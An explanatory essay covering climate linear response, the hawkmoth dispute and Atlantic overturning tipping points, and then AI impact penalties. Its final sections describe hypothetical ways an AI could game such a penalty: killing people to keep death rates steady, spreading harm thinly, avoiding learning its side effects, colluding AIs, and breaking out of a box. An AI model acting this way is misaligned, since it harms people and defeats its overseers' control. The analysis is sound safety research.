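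Wormell and Gottwald tested this in a model where many such units drive one further logistic map. In one version, the combined push stayed noisy however many units contributed. Their statistical test clearly rejected linear response with 16 units, but the results with 1,024 were consistent with it. In another version, the noise averaged out as the number of units grew. The results with 1,024 units were again consistent with linear response, but the test decisively rejected it with 32,768. With so many units, the push was almost constant, so the driven map behaved like a single logistic map. Even with a noisy push, linear response would fail if all the units had the same value of a.

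In a follow-up, *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, Wormell and Gottwald (2019) examined averages over all the units, including units that influence each other through their mean. The average of uncoupled units responded smoothly when the values of a were spread smoothly between 3.7 and 3.8, but not when the units had only three different values of a, however many units there were. The table summarises the conditions they found.

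| Units on their own | Average of uncoupled units | Average of many coupled units | Infinitely many coupled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| respond smoothly | smooth | smooth | depends on the motion of the mean |
| respond roughly, with a smooth spread of a | smooth in practice | smooth in practice | depends on the motion of the mean |
| respond roughly, with a few values of a | rough | smooth in practice | rough |

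Coupling helps smooth the response of a finite system because the mean of its M units fluctuates by about 1/√M, and these fluctuations act on every unit like weak noise. With infinitely many units this noise vanishes, and the response depends on how the mean behaves. The response can be smooth if the mean settles to a steady value or a regular cycle, but the mean can also be chaotic, as in Kaneko's coupled maps. Wormell and Gottwald built an example in which every unit obeys linear response on its own but the average of the coupled system does not.

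The climate has much variety and small-scale noise, so it plausibly resembles the favourable cases. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from simulations of simple maps and from arguments that Wormell and Gottwald call heuristic. They also found a two-variable map in which a smooth spread of parameters removed only the largest jumps.

Ruelle (2018), in *Linear response theory for diffeomorphisms with tangencies of stable and unstable manifolds*, suggests without a rigorous proof that linear response may hold despite folding of the kind found in the logistic map, if the attractor has enough shrinking directions. *On linear response for discontinuous perturbations of smooth endomorphisms* (2024) shows that some systems with abrupt breaks in their rules also respond linearly.

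### The hawkmoth dispute

A forcing is a deliberate change to a model's equations, but those equations already contain small errors. If small changes to the equations could change the statistics abruptly, these errors might ruin a climate projection. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues have pressed this concern. *Climate modelling and structural stability* explains that philosophers call it the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

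The usual remedy for sensitive dependence is to replace a single forecast with an ensemble and report probabilities. *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* argues that this remedy fails when the equations contain an error. All the runs share the error, so their spread doesn't reveal it.

For example, suppose the true rule is the logistic map with a = 3.9999906 and the modeller uses a = 4. This introduces an error of at most about two millionths in a single step. If the modeller starts an ensemble within 10⁻¹⁰ of the true state, 0.3, its runs are unrelated to the truth by about step 20 but stay close to each other until about step 30. Between those steps, the forecast is wrong but looks reliable because the runs agree.

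In their reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that errors in a model's equations seem in some cases to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but they question how common such cases are. Frigg and Smith answer in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that their own claim covers only models whose dynamics are structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change to the equations can alter the pattern of possible trajectories. They claim that errors in such a model's equations limit its ability to give probabilities that are useful for decisions.

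Climate models may not meet that condition, but structural instability does not by itself make averages jump. Baladi describes a theorem by Dmitry Dolgopyat that establishes linear response for some systems that need not be structurally stable. The kind of prediction also matters. In the logistic example, the error spoils a forecast from a known state long before it spoils the averages. The faulty model's long-run statistics stay close to the true ones for hundreds of thousands of steps, until the true system settles into its cycle of ten.

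Frigg and Smith's argument is therefore strongest against detailed probability forecasts from a known starting state, and weaker against projections of global averages. The response experiments are evidence against large jumps in those averages, but they varied only carbon dioxide. A more direct test would be to make many small changes to other parts of a climate model's equations and check whether its regional statistics, which local planners rely on, change in proportion.

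## When a tiny difference changes the averages

Even a one-off perturbation can permanently change a system's averages if the system is close to the border between two regimes.

A cooling magnet is a simple example. Above 770 °C, the atoms in a grain of iron have their magnetism pointing in all directions, so the grain as a whole has none. Below that temperature, neighbouring atoms line up, and a small enough grain becomes magnetised in one of two opposite, equally favoured directions. A slight excess of atoms pointing one way during cooling determines which direction it takes, and the grain can then keep that direction for years. Lava records the Earth's magnetic field in the same way. The field is too weak to remagnetise most cold rock, but it is strong enough to bias the direction of magnetisation while the rock cools.

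Let m be the grain's magnetisation, scaled so that its two final values are +1 and −1. A standard simplified equation for the grain once it is cold enough is

dm/dt = m − m³

A grain that starts at 10⁻¹⁰ ends at +1, and one that starts at −10⁻¹⁰ ends at −1. The difference between them grows exponentially at first, as in a chaotic system, and becomes large after about 23 units of time. The grains' long-run averages differ by 2, whereas two runs of the logistic map have the same long-run average even after they separate, because they still visit the same values in the same proportions.

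### Basins, boundaries and edge states

The set of starting states that lead to one attractor is its basin of attraction. In the magnet equation, all positive values belong to the basin of +1 and all negative values to the basin of −1. The basin boundary is the single point m = 0, where a grain would stay forever if nothing disturbed it.

Away from the boundary, a small difference has no lasting effect. Near m = 1, it shrinks as e^(−2t). If the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a shift of 10⁻¹⁰ reverses the final direction of only one grain in 20 billion.

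In a system with many variables, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, and a trajectory that starts exactly on it stays on it. Lohmann and Lucarini (2024), in *Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, describe how such trajectories settle into an edge state, which attracts trajectories on the boundary but repels those on either side. An edge state resembles a mountain pass, the lowest point on a ridge between two valleys. Some researchers call an edge state with chaotic motion a Melancholia state.

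A chaotic edge state usually lies on a fractal boundary, so folded that the two basins interleave at ever finer scales. A shift of size δ can then change the outcome for a share of starting states proportional to δ^α, where α is less than 1. For a smooth boundary, α equals 1. If α is 0.1, a shift of 10⁻¹⁰ can change the outcome for roughly a tenth of starting states, and a shift a thousand times smaller can still change it for about a twentieth. Lohmann and Lucarini note that α may be very close to zero in climate models. In that case, even the long-run statistics, Lorenz's second kind of prediction, depend on details too small to measure.

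### Crossing the boundary by chance

A system that starts well inside one basin can still leave it if random disturbances keep pushing it. For example, very clean water can stay liquid several degrees below freezing. Its molecules constantly form ice crystals far too small to see, most of which melt again. But when chance molecular motion makes one exceed a critical size, it keeps growing, and the heat it releases can warm the water from −5 °C to 0 °C within seconds.

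Adding random kicks to the magnet equation shows how much the wait depends on the kicks' strength. One time unit in the table is how long a small difference near the boundary takes to grow 2.7-fold.

| Typical fluctuation, as a share of the distance to the boundary | Average wait before the magnet reverses |
|---|---|
| 16% | 660 |
| 11% | 98,000 |
| 8% | 2 billion |

Halving the fluctuations makes the wait for the magnet to reverse direction about three million times longer. A magnet with noise has only one long-run average, zero, because it eventually spends equal time in both directions. But if the wait is two billion time units, no one will observe the magnet long enough to see that average.

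### Two states of the Atlantic

The most studied candidate for this behaviour in the climate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools until it is dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The heat it carries north helps keep northern Europe mild. At 26°N the flow is about 17 million cubic metres a second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv).

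The flow partly sustains itself. It brings salt north, and salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes lighter and the flow weakens further. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that this feedback can produce two stable states under the same conditions. In a stripped-down version of his model, s is how much saltier the tropical Atlantic is than the north, scaled so that at s = 1 the effect of salt on density exactly cancels that of temperature:

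q = 1 − s
ds/dt = F − |q|s

Here q is the strength of the flow and F is the rate at which rain and meltwater freshen the north. With F = 0.2, there is a strong stable flow (q = 0.72) and a weak, reversed one (q = −0.17). An unstable state at q = 0.28 forms the boundary between them. Two starts that differ only slightly but fall on opposite sides of this boundary lead to different flows.

As F rises, the strong state and the boundary approach each other. At F = 0.2, a one-off change in s must exceed 0.45 to stop the strong flow, but at F = 0.249 a change of 0.06 is enough. At F = 0.25 they meet and disappear, leaving only the weak flow. Linear response fails there too, because a tiny increase in F causes a large jump in the average.

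Far more detailed models also have two regimes. In *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023), researchers slowly forced the circulation to collapse in CESM, the model behind the thirty-run ensemble, and then reversed the forcing. The circulation recovered only when the forcing was much weaker than it had been at the collapse. Between those two levels, the circulation could be strong or weak, depending on its history.

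### Ten runs for each emissions path

In *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025) looked for such regimes in PlaSim-LSG, a simplified model of the whole climate with about 100,000 variables. At 360 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, the 1995 level, the model can have either a strong circulation close to today's or a weak one that nearly stops north of 46°N. Both persisted through 4,000-year runs. In the weak state, parts of the northern hemisphere are more than 10 °C colder and the tropical rain belt lies further south.

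They then ran the model ten times under each of three standard emissions paths, from 1995 to the year 3000. The starting states came from a 2,000-year run at 360 ppm.

| Emissions path | Carbon dioxide | Atlantic circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | briefly above 460 ppm | stayed strong |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | above 460 ppm after 2050 | stayed strong in some runs, collapsed in others |
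| High (SSP4-6.0) | above 460 ppm after 2050 | collapsed in all ten runs, starting after 2100 |

Under the intermediate path, global warming differed by up to 1 °C between runs with a strong circulation and runs with a weak one. In the CESM ensemble, runs with identical forcing differed by only about 0.4 °C in 2100.

These ten runs don't prove that a tiny difference is enough, because states taken from a long run can differ noticeably in the ocean as well as in the weather. A separate experiment, which Börner and colleagues ran to find the edge state, comes closer to proving it. They took one starting state that led to the strong circulation and one that led to the weak one, and computed nine evenly spaced states in between. They ran the model from each state, picked two neighbours with different outcomes, and divided the gap between them in the same way, making it ten times smaller each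 round. They let the final pair run until the two separated, then repeated the procedure from there. At a constant 360 ppm, pairs of runs that started with closely matching oceans kept ending in different regimes.

After 39 repetitions they had followed the boundary for about 1,400 years, which took some 70,000 years of simulation. On the edge state, the circulation strengthens and weakens about every 120 years, in swings of roughly 3 to 10 Sv. When sea ice covers the Labrador Sea, the water beneath it can't lose enough heat to sink, and the circulation is weak. When the ice retreats, sinking resumes and the circulation strengthens, until fresh water and ice spread again.

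The deep North Atlantic is less salty in the edge state than in either of the two regimes, so a collapse might begin with some quantities moving in an unexpected direction.

### When a regime disappears

Börner and colleagues attribute the split under the intermediate path to a boundary crisis, the chaotic counterpart of the merger at F = 0.25 in Stommel's model. They argue that somewhere between 360 and 460 ppm the strong regime collides with the edge state and stops being an attractor. It leaves behind a "ghost state", where the circulation can linger for a long time before it collapses.

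At 460 ppm, the circulation in a run that started from the old strong state stayed fairly strong for 1,300 years. It then dropped below 5 Sv, went through six large swings, recovered briefly to 22 Sv and finally collapsed after 2,700 years. In another test at 460 ppm, eleven runs started from closely spaced states. Some collapsed after 400 to 500 years and others took more than 6,000, while two had not collapsed after 7,000.

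On this account, the low path mostly stays below the crisis, so the strong regime survives. The high path pushes the ocean past the ghost state too quickly for it to linger. The intermediate path leaves the runs near the ghost state, where small differences determine how long each run stays there.

The explanation fits the runs, but it is partly an inference. Börner and colleagues also considered whether the strong regime still exists at 460 ppm and the boundary has just moved past the starting state. They reject this mainly because trajectories wander between the old strong state and the edge state, and because the regions occupied by the two states touch on a graph of two salinity differences. Two regions can overlap on such a graph and still be separate in the full space of 100,000 variables. The two runs that survived 7,000 years also leave some doubt.

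### The same split in a more detailed model

A similar split had already appeared in a model with a much finer grid, from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS). *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (Romanou, Rind and colleagues, 2022) describes ten runs of the model under the same intermediate emissions path, with different starting states. After 400 years, the circulation was strong in eight runs and had shut down in two. Many earlier experiments had added fresh water to the ocean to trigger a shutdown, but these runs did not. *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation* (Orbe, Rind and colleagues) reports that by 2400 the global average temperature in winter was about 1 °C lower in the two collapsed runs.

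Börner and colleagues plotted three of the GISS runs on their graph of salinity differences and found that the runs diverged in the region where PlaSim-LSG has its edge state. This hints at a shared cause. But Romanou and colleagues attribute the split to the random drift and melting of sea ice in the Irminger Sea, east of Greenland, and sea ice in PlaSim-LSG does not drift, so the causes may differ.

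The two models also differ in their eventual outcomes. In PlaSim-LSG at 460 ppm, nearly all runs ended in collapse. In the GISS model, a run that was still collapsed in 2500 later recovered, according to Börner and colleagues. The GISS split may therefore be a very long but temporary departure within one regime. A difference that lasts for centuries still changes any average that people would use, but it doesn't prove that there are two permanent climates.

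Less dramatic splits can appear sooner. *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate* reports that in a large ensemble with CESM2, the successor to CESM, the spread of surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic more than doubles by the middle of this century. The runs follow distinct paths depending on where and how strongly water sinks. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, attributes the divergence to random differences in the atmosphere that the ocean, air and sea ice then amplify.

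### How close is the real Atlantic?

Nobody could observe such a split in the real ocean, because the ocean has only one history. *Optimal Transition Paths for AMOC Collapse and Recovery* (2023) notes that there is no observational evidence of even one switch during the historical period. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the circulation has switched before.

Carbon dioxide is now at about 430 ppm, within the range where Börner and colleagues place the crisis. However, they warn against reading their runs as projections. The model simplifies sea ice and sinking water, and the runs leave out methane, aerosols and changes in land use. No one knows whether the real climate has such a crisis at any concentration.

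In *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) ask whether climate models make the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) too unstable. Oceanographers used to suspect the opposite. When modelling groups extended their simulations to 2300, the deep circulation vanished in at least one model under every emissions path, and in every model under the highest. But measurements show no downward trend so far, and some of the models warm too much in response to carbon dioxide or react too strongly when aerosols disappear from the air. Either fault could cause a collapse that would not happen in reality.

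Random fluctuations alone are unlikely to stop the circulation in its present state. *Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse* (Chapman, Ashwin and colleagues, 2024) examined four climate models under pre-industrial conditions. In one of them, the ten-year average flow was 15.3 Sv and typically varied by 0.39 Sv, so a fall to 5 Sv, the paper's definition of collapse, would be a deviation of more than 26 standard deviations. That model probably varies too little, since measured yearly fluctuations are about twice as large as the model's. Doubling the variability would still leave collapse 13 standard deviations away. Close to a threshold, however, a factor of two can matter as much as it does in the magnet table.

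Chapman and colleagues found in a simple box model that the circulation became more likely to collapse by chance as meltwater brought it closer to its threshold. Noise lowered the risk in one case, where the meltwater pushed the circulation past its threshold only temporarily. Without noise, all the runs would have collapsed, but random fluctuations presumably carried some of them back.

Early-warning signs might show how close the threshold is. A system near a threshold usually fluctuates more and recovers more slowly, and some researchers have read such signs in ocean records as evidence that a collapse could come this century. But *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) points out that in some models the strength of the circulation shows no such signs before the circulation collapses. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping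 points* (2024) suggests monitoring the quantities that change most on the way to the edge state, because random fluctuations tend to grow in that direction as the threshold approaches.

### What can still be predicted

Near a boundary, the outcome of one run may be unpredictable while the share of runs with each outcome is steady. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, measured this share in a box model fitted to a detailed British climate model. They ran the model 20,000 times, each time raising the fresh water entering the North Atlantic from 0 to 0.39 Sv over 200 years and holding it there for another 2,000. Each run had different random noise, which stands in for the weather. The Atlantic circulation collapsed in 21% of the runs.

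The 21% isn't a forecast, because the model has only two changing variables, the salinities of the northern and tropical Atlantic, and 0.39 Sv is far more fresh water than Greenland is expected to supply. Within the model, though, the figure is precise, and another 20,000 runs would typically give a share within about 0.4 percentage points of it. By contrast, the two collapses in ten GISS runs are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

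The earlier formula for the error of an average needs an extra term in such a system. Suppose a run ends in the weak regime with probability p, and that the two regimes differ by Δ in some average. Across the ensemble, the variance of an average over a time T is then roughly

2τσ²/T + p(1−p)Δ²

The first term comes from ordinary variability within a regime and shrinks as the average covers more years. The second shrinks only once T is long enough for single runs to switch between regimes many times. With p = 0.2 and Δ = 1 °C, the second term gives a standard deviation of 0.4 °C for both thirty-year and three-hundred-year averages. The ensemble mean would be 0.2 °C below the temperature of the strong regime, and no single run would have that climate.

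An average is therefore steady only within one regime. Near a boundary, the average within each regime and the probability of ending up in that regime remain stable. A tiny perturbation can move a single run from one regime to another, but across a large ensemble, moves in each direction are about equally common, so the probability barely changes. A forcing changes the probability. In the box model, the effect depended on how fast the forcing changed as well as by how much. Without noise, a very slow increase in fresh water stopped the circulation at 0.53 Sv, whereas an increase over 200 years stopped it at 0.41 Sv. With noise, the slow increase stopped it at 0.43 Sv on average.

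Researchers can also update the probability for a particular run as it proceeds. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on 200-year stretches of simulated circulation strength. The network could often distinguish runs that would collapse from runs that wouldn't, even 150 to 200 years ahead, when the usual warning signs were no better than guessing. It learned from tens of thousands of collapses in the same box model, and no comparable training data exist for the real Atlantic.

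Assigning probabilities also requires a list of the regimes, and there may be more than two. At a single level of freshwater forcing, Lohmann and Lucarini's ocean model has at least seven regimes, three with a very weak circulation and four with a vigorous one. *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems* (2026) reports that some regimes have almost the same overall strength and differ mainly in the pattern of their currents. A perturbation could then permanently change the temperature of one part of the Atlantic while leaving the strength of its circulation almost unchanged.

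## Which variables could anchor an AI impact penalty

Many averages stay steady when an AI system only stirs the air, at least away from the border between two regimes. An average used in an impact penalty must also change when people are harmed, and averages that meet both conditions are harder to find.

### The world with the AI switched off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider AI systems so powerful that an innocent goal becomes dangerous. An AI told to filter spam, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they would have it maximise

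U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The AI can easily get close to the upper limit of u, so it can't make up for an enormous impact with ever greater success. In Armstrong's earlier blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI gets credit for each paper clip up to a thousand and none after that.

The penalty compares the world with a baseline where nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that baseline a definite probability, the designers would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means the signal gets through, and ¬X means the gas blocks it. The AI predicts the future in each case, and R measures how much the two predictions differ. Later research on side effects also tends to use inaction as its baseline, according to *A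 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

The two futures can never match in every detail, since one contains a running AI and the other doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of averaged or rounded variables. All the worlds that agree form one cell. The list would have millions or even billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that the AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody would have to measure them, because the AI only has to estimate the probability of each cell. One version of the penalty is the largest difference for any single cell:

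R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

Probabilities matter here because a minor action can swing a major outcome. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should not count as a high impact, because many minor effects could have swung such a close vote. If the AI can't foresee the apricots' effect, Alice's chance of winning is the same with either breakfast and the penalty is zero. But if the AI knows the voter well enough to be certain, serving apricots raises Alice's chance from 0 to 100%.

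In a footnote, they add that the AI's limitations help to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. If the AI can't predict a variable precisely, perhaps because the variable is chaotic, its two probabilities are likely to be closer together.

### Four sample variables

Armstrong and Levinstein name four variables as examples. They don't say how much each one varies naturally, so the spreads in this table are rough estimates.

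| Variable | Averaging time | Natural spread | What would move it | Serious harm that could leave it unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure in Dhaka | 1 month | 1 hPa, or 0.1% | monsoon lows, cyclones, a large loss of air | a pandemic that kills most people |
| Night-time brightness at the South Pole | one polar night | 10%, after allowing for the Moon's cycle | cloud, aurora, lamps, mirrors in orbit | a worldwide dictatorship |
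| Rotation of Jupiter's moon Io | 10 years | under one part in a million | a giant impact, large-scale mining of Io | human extinction |
| Closing prices in Shanghai | averaging helps little | 20% a year ahead | news, government policy, war | mass surveillance that leaves profits intact |

Air pressure in Dhaka on a particular day cannot be predicted more than about two weeks ahead, but the monthly average is steady. Changing the average pressure by 1 hPa everywhere on Earth would require adding or removing about five trillion tonnes of air. Monitoring average pressure would therefore reveal an AI that was removing the atmosphere, but few other disasters.

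Io is steadier still, because tides have locked its rotation to its orbit, as they did for our Moon. Io could help protect people on Earth despite its distance, because the AI estimates R before it acts, so a variable doesn't have to give early warning. If any takeover of the Earth would end a thousand years later with machines breaking up Io for raw materials, an AI that foresaw this would incur the penalty today. But a takeover that never spread beyond the Earth would leave Io unchanged.

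Share prices are closer to human affairs, but they don't vary around a fixed mean. If daily changes are independent and typically 1.3%, the price typically moves about 20% over a year's trading. The average price over that year still typically differs from the starting price by about 12%. AI Impacts considers it likely that markets are partly chaotic, and adds that past patterns are a poor guide because traders look for them and respond.

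### Finding a hundredth of a degree

Global temperature looks like a better choice, since it is fairly steady and affects everyone. In the CESM climate ensemble, 30 runs with identical forcing spanned about 0.4 °C in 2100. Thirty draws from a bell curve typically span about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.1 °C. Two runs then typically differ by √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14 °C, by chance.

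Suppose that an AI's activities warm the planet by Δ = 0.01 °C. A researcher runs a climate model N times with those activities and N times without them. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/N), so for the effect to equal two standard errors, the researcher needs

N = 8(s/Δ)² = 800

runs for each case. Even then, chance would push the measured difference below the two-error threshold half the time.

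The IPCC estimated in 2021 that warming the planet by 0.01 °C takes about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is roughly half a year of humanity's emissions. By that estimate, the chance difference between two runs is as large as the warming from almost eight years of emissions.

If the model responds linearly, the researcher can use less computation by simulating a hundred times the emissions, which should produce 1 °C of warming, and dividing the result by a hundred. A single pair of runs then estimates the original effect to within about 0.0014 °C. The method fails if the larger forcing crosses a threshold that the smaller one would not reach.

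The real climate runs only once, so no such comparison is possible with it. The penalty has to be calculated from the AI's own model of the world, which Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge is a weakness. An AI that can modify itself might change the part that estimates probabilities, which would change the meaning of R.

### What averages leave out

A good average is steady because no single part of it matters much, but harm usually happens to particular people. About 60 million people die each year. Even if all those deaths were independent, chance would make the total vary by about 8,000, and epidemics and heatwaves make it vary far more. An AI that killed a thousand people would therefore hardly change the probability of any annual total, so an impact penalty based on worldwide deaths would be tiny for what most people would call a disaster.

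More specific variables could capture such harms, but many of them are sensitive to small events. Who wins a close election, which start-up survives and which people are born can all depend on a chance meeting or a missed train. If the penalty counted every difference in such outcomes, it would be large for any AI that acted at all.

In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 LessWrong discussion, one contributor expected things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, to dominate impact penalties in the real world. The contributor suggested that this might matter less if the AI couldn't perceive such details, because states that differed only in their air molecules would then look the same to it. The elections would still affect the penalty, because any useful AI would know about them.

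Designers could instead choose the important variables by hand, but a general penalty was meant to avoid the need to specify everything people value. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that deciding which variables matter is itself a complicated value judgement.

### Many variables and short windows

Armstrong and Levinstein propose using a huge number of variables to make up for the gaps in any one. The arithmetic partly supports this. If an AI shifts a variable with a bell-shaped distribution by a small fraction d of its standard deviation, the probability of any range of values changes by at most about 0.4d, which is negligible when d is one ten-thousandth. But if the AI shifts a billion independent variables by that much, some combination of them shifts by 3.2 standard deviations, and the probability of some outcomes changes by almost 90 percentage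 points.

That sensitivity could also keep the penalty near its maximum whatever the AI did, which would give it no reason to prefer a harmless action to a harmful one. Armstrong and Levinstein would exclude the AI's own electricity use from the list but allow a whole county's consumption, where the AI's share might be lost in the noise. However, an effect that is lost in one variable may be obvious in a billion taken together. Arbital warns that this problem could appear late in an AI's development. A simple system may see few consequences of its actions and behave cautiously during training, then lose its caution once it understands that every action affects everything.

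The formula for R given above has the opposite problem: it can give a tiny penalty when an AI changes the world a lot, because it measures the change in one cell at a time. Suppose there are just twenty variables, each with ten equally likely ranges of values. They define 10²⁰ cells, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. An AI could move the world into cells that would otherwise never occur, and R would stay around 10⁻²⁰ as long as the outcomes remained equally spread out. The penalty would become large only if the AI made one cell much more likely than that.

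Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could also work. One compromise is to compare each variable separately and use the largest change in probability. A billion negligible shifts would then add no more to the penalty than one, while a large shift in any variable would count in full. However, an AI could keep the penalty small by spreading a harmful effect thinly over many variables.

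Designers can also limit how far ahead the comparison extends. In the comments on Armstrong's blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an AI in a well-insulated box, with a penalty that covers only the world outside the box over the next hour. People would then sterilise the box and look inside.

An hour is too short for most butterfly effects in the weather. Sound travels about 1,200 km in that time, and simulated storm clouds take 6 to 12 hours to become unrelated. But an AI that broke out through the internet could disrupt the Shanghai stock exchange within seconds. A one-hour window therefore excludes slow accidental effects but covers fast deliberate ones. It does not cover a computer virus that waits two hours, unless planting it disturbs one of the variables straight away.

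The arrangement also exempts the AI's answer from the penalty, since people read it only after the hour has passed. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a similar exemption for an AI's messages and warn that these could still be very dangerous. Christiano thought that good physical containment would achieve much the same in such simple cases, and doubted that a more generally useful penalty was possible.

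### Same odds, different outcome

The most direct answer to the butterfly effect is to compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park distinguishes two kinds of dependence to explain why this works. Suppose a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado strikes Texas a month later. The tornado depends counterfactually on the flap, because without the flap it very probably would not have happened. Any change that far in the past "re-rolls the dice" for the weather, and a tornado at a particular place and time is always unlikely. But the tornado does not depend probabilistically on the flap, because its probability is the same either way.

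Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, because no version of it could reach Texas in time. With the butterfly, many slightly different flaps lead to a tornado and many others don't. The proportions are the same whether or not it flaps, so the effect disappears when the flaps are grouped together.

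A toy example shows how both can be true at once. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of 1,000 small events happen, one of which is a sneeze. Given the other 999 events, the sneeze always determines whether there is a hurricane. But if someone is only 99% sure whether each of those 999 events happens, the sneeze changes the hurricane's probability by about two billionths.

The order of the calculation therefore matters. Armstrong's blog post specifies that the AI should estimate the probability of a type of world with itself switched on, then with itself switched off, and then subtract. If it instead estimated the difference between the two actual worlds, it would find a large impact as soon as it suspected that its existence would move a hurricane somewhere, even if it had no idea where. In the climate example, if the AI has no lasting influence on the climate, two runs still differ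 by 0.11 °C on average, but the difference between the two probability distributions is zero.

Comparing probabilities also closes a loophole that Arbital describes. If the penalty counts how far air molecules move, and any action moves them all, an AI could form a hurricane over a city it wants to destroy without adding to its penalty. An accidental disturbance leaves the city's risk of a hurricane unchanged, while a deliberate hurricane raises it to near certainty. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, and that controlling it would require daily adjustments as errors grew. An AI that succeeded would change the probabilities, so a penalty that included them would increase.

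Park's argument applies to the distant future and assumes that the weather is chaotic in the ordinary mathematical sense. Over the next few days, a small push can still change the odds, because the weather in that period remains correlated with its state today.

A more serious difficulty is that the penalty depends on what the AI knows. In an example from Arbital, an AI might be able to release poison without penalty as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Coarse-graining partly answers this, because the number of victims can be predictable even when their identities aren't. But a thousand deaths would still be too few to stand out in the worldwide total, so the list of variables would need local or more specific figures. The AI would also have a reason not to investigate side effects, since the penalty wouldn't count consequences it can't foresee.

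### Cancelling the butterfly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a different objection in the comments on Armstrong's post. He expected an AI with a coarse-grained penalty to use "massive-scale nanotech" to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI, so the penalty would give the AI a reason to control everything instead of keeping its influence small.

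Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and inaction has almost no penalty, any plan with a weighted penalty above 1 is worse than inaction. Designers therefore need a penalty that exceeds 1 for nanotechnology on that scale but leaves some useful actions worthwhile.

Nanotechnology that could hold every listed variable at its expected value would also keep the penalty near zero. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values. Their long list is meant to catch the AI before it gains that control. This works only if the penalty counts disturbances during the takeover even if the AI later reverses them.

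Yudkowsky also found the sealed box unsatisfactory, because even switching transistors has effects that spread and grow. In his example, an AI answers a mathematical question with "yes", someone sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of the box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

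Christiano answered that the penalty uses the AI's current beliefs, and that shuffling electrons hardly changes the probability of any particular event. With enough random input, a chaotic system settles into the same distribution of outcomes whatever the AI's electrons do.

Christiano has the better argument about the weather. To cancel the effect of the sneeze, the AI would have to know what the weather would have been without it, and even the random motion of air molecules may make that unknowable. The AI could restore only the usual statistics of the weather, which the sneeze has not changed.

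The objection is much stronger for effects that the AI can predict. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer, foresees a fall in the worldwide death rate and kills enough people to keep the rate constant. The AI can do this because the death rate is a steady average and a cure would lower it by a predictable amount. Changes to the variables that best withstand chaos are therefore among the easiest for an AI to cancel.

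A different baseline can weaken this incentive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) discusses three baselines. Comparing the world with its starting state penalises the AI for changes it didn't cause, such as the weather. Comparing it with a world in which the AI never acted avoids that problem. The study uses a third, the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the AI isn't penalised repeatedly for the effects of one action. Once the AI has released a cure, the lower death rate is part of the baseline, and killing people to reverse it would count as a new impact.

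The same feature removes any reason for the AI to repair accidental damage. If the AI knocks over a lamp and starts a fire, the spreading fire becomes part of the baseline, and putting it out counts as a change. The penalty for knocking over the lamp must therefore include all the fire's later effects, which again requires long forecasts.

Baselines can also fail when there are several AIs. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs are each ready to take over the other's task, each can correctly predict that the world would be much the same without it. Both then receive a low penalty, however much they change the world together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others, but they regard this as a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

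### Penalties for today's agents

Researchers have mostly tested impact penalties in worlds too simple for butterfly effects to arise. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that these penalties apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, where an AI moves between squares on a small map. The penalties require the AI to observe the state of its environment, which is impossible in an open-ended setting. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating a finished system. One such test replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them.

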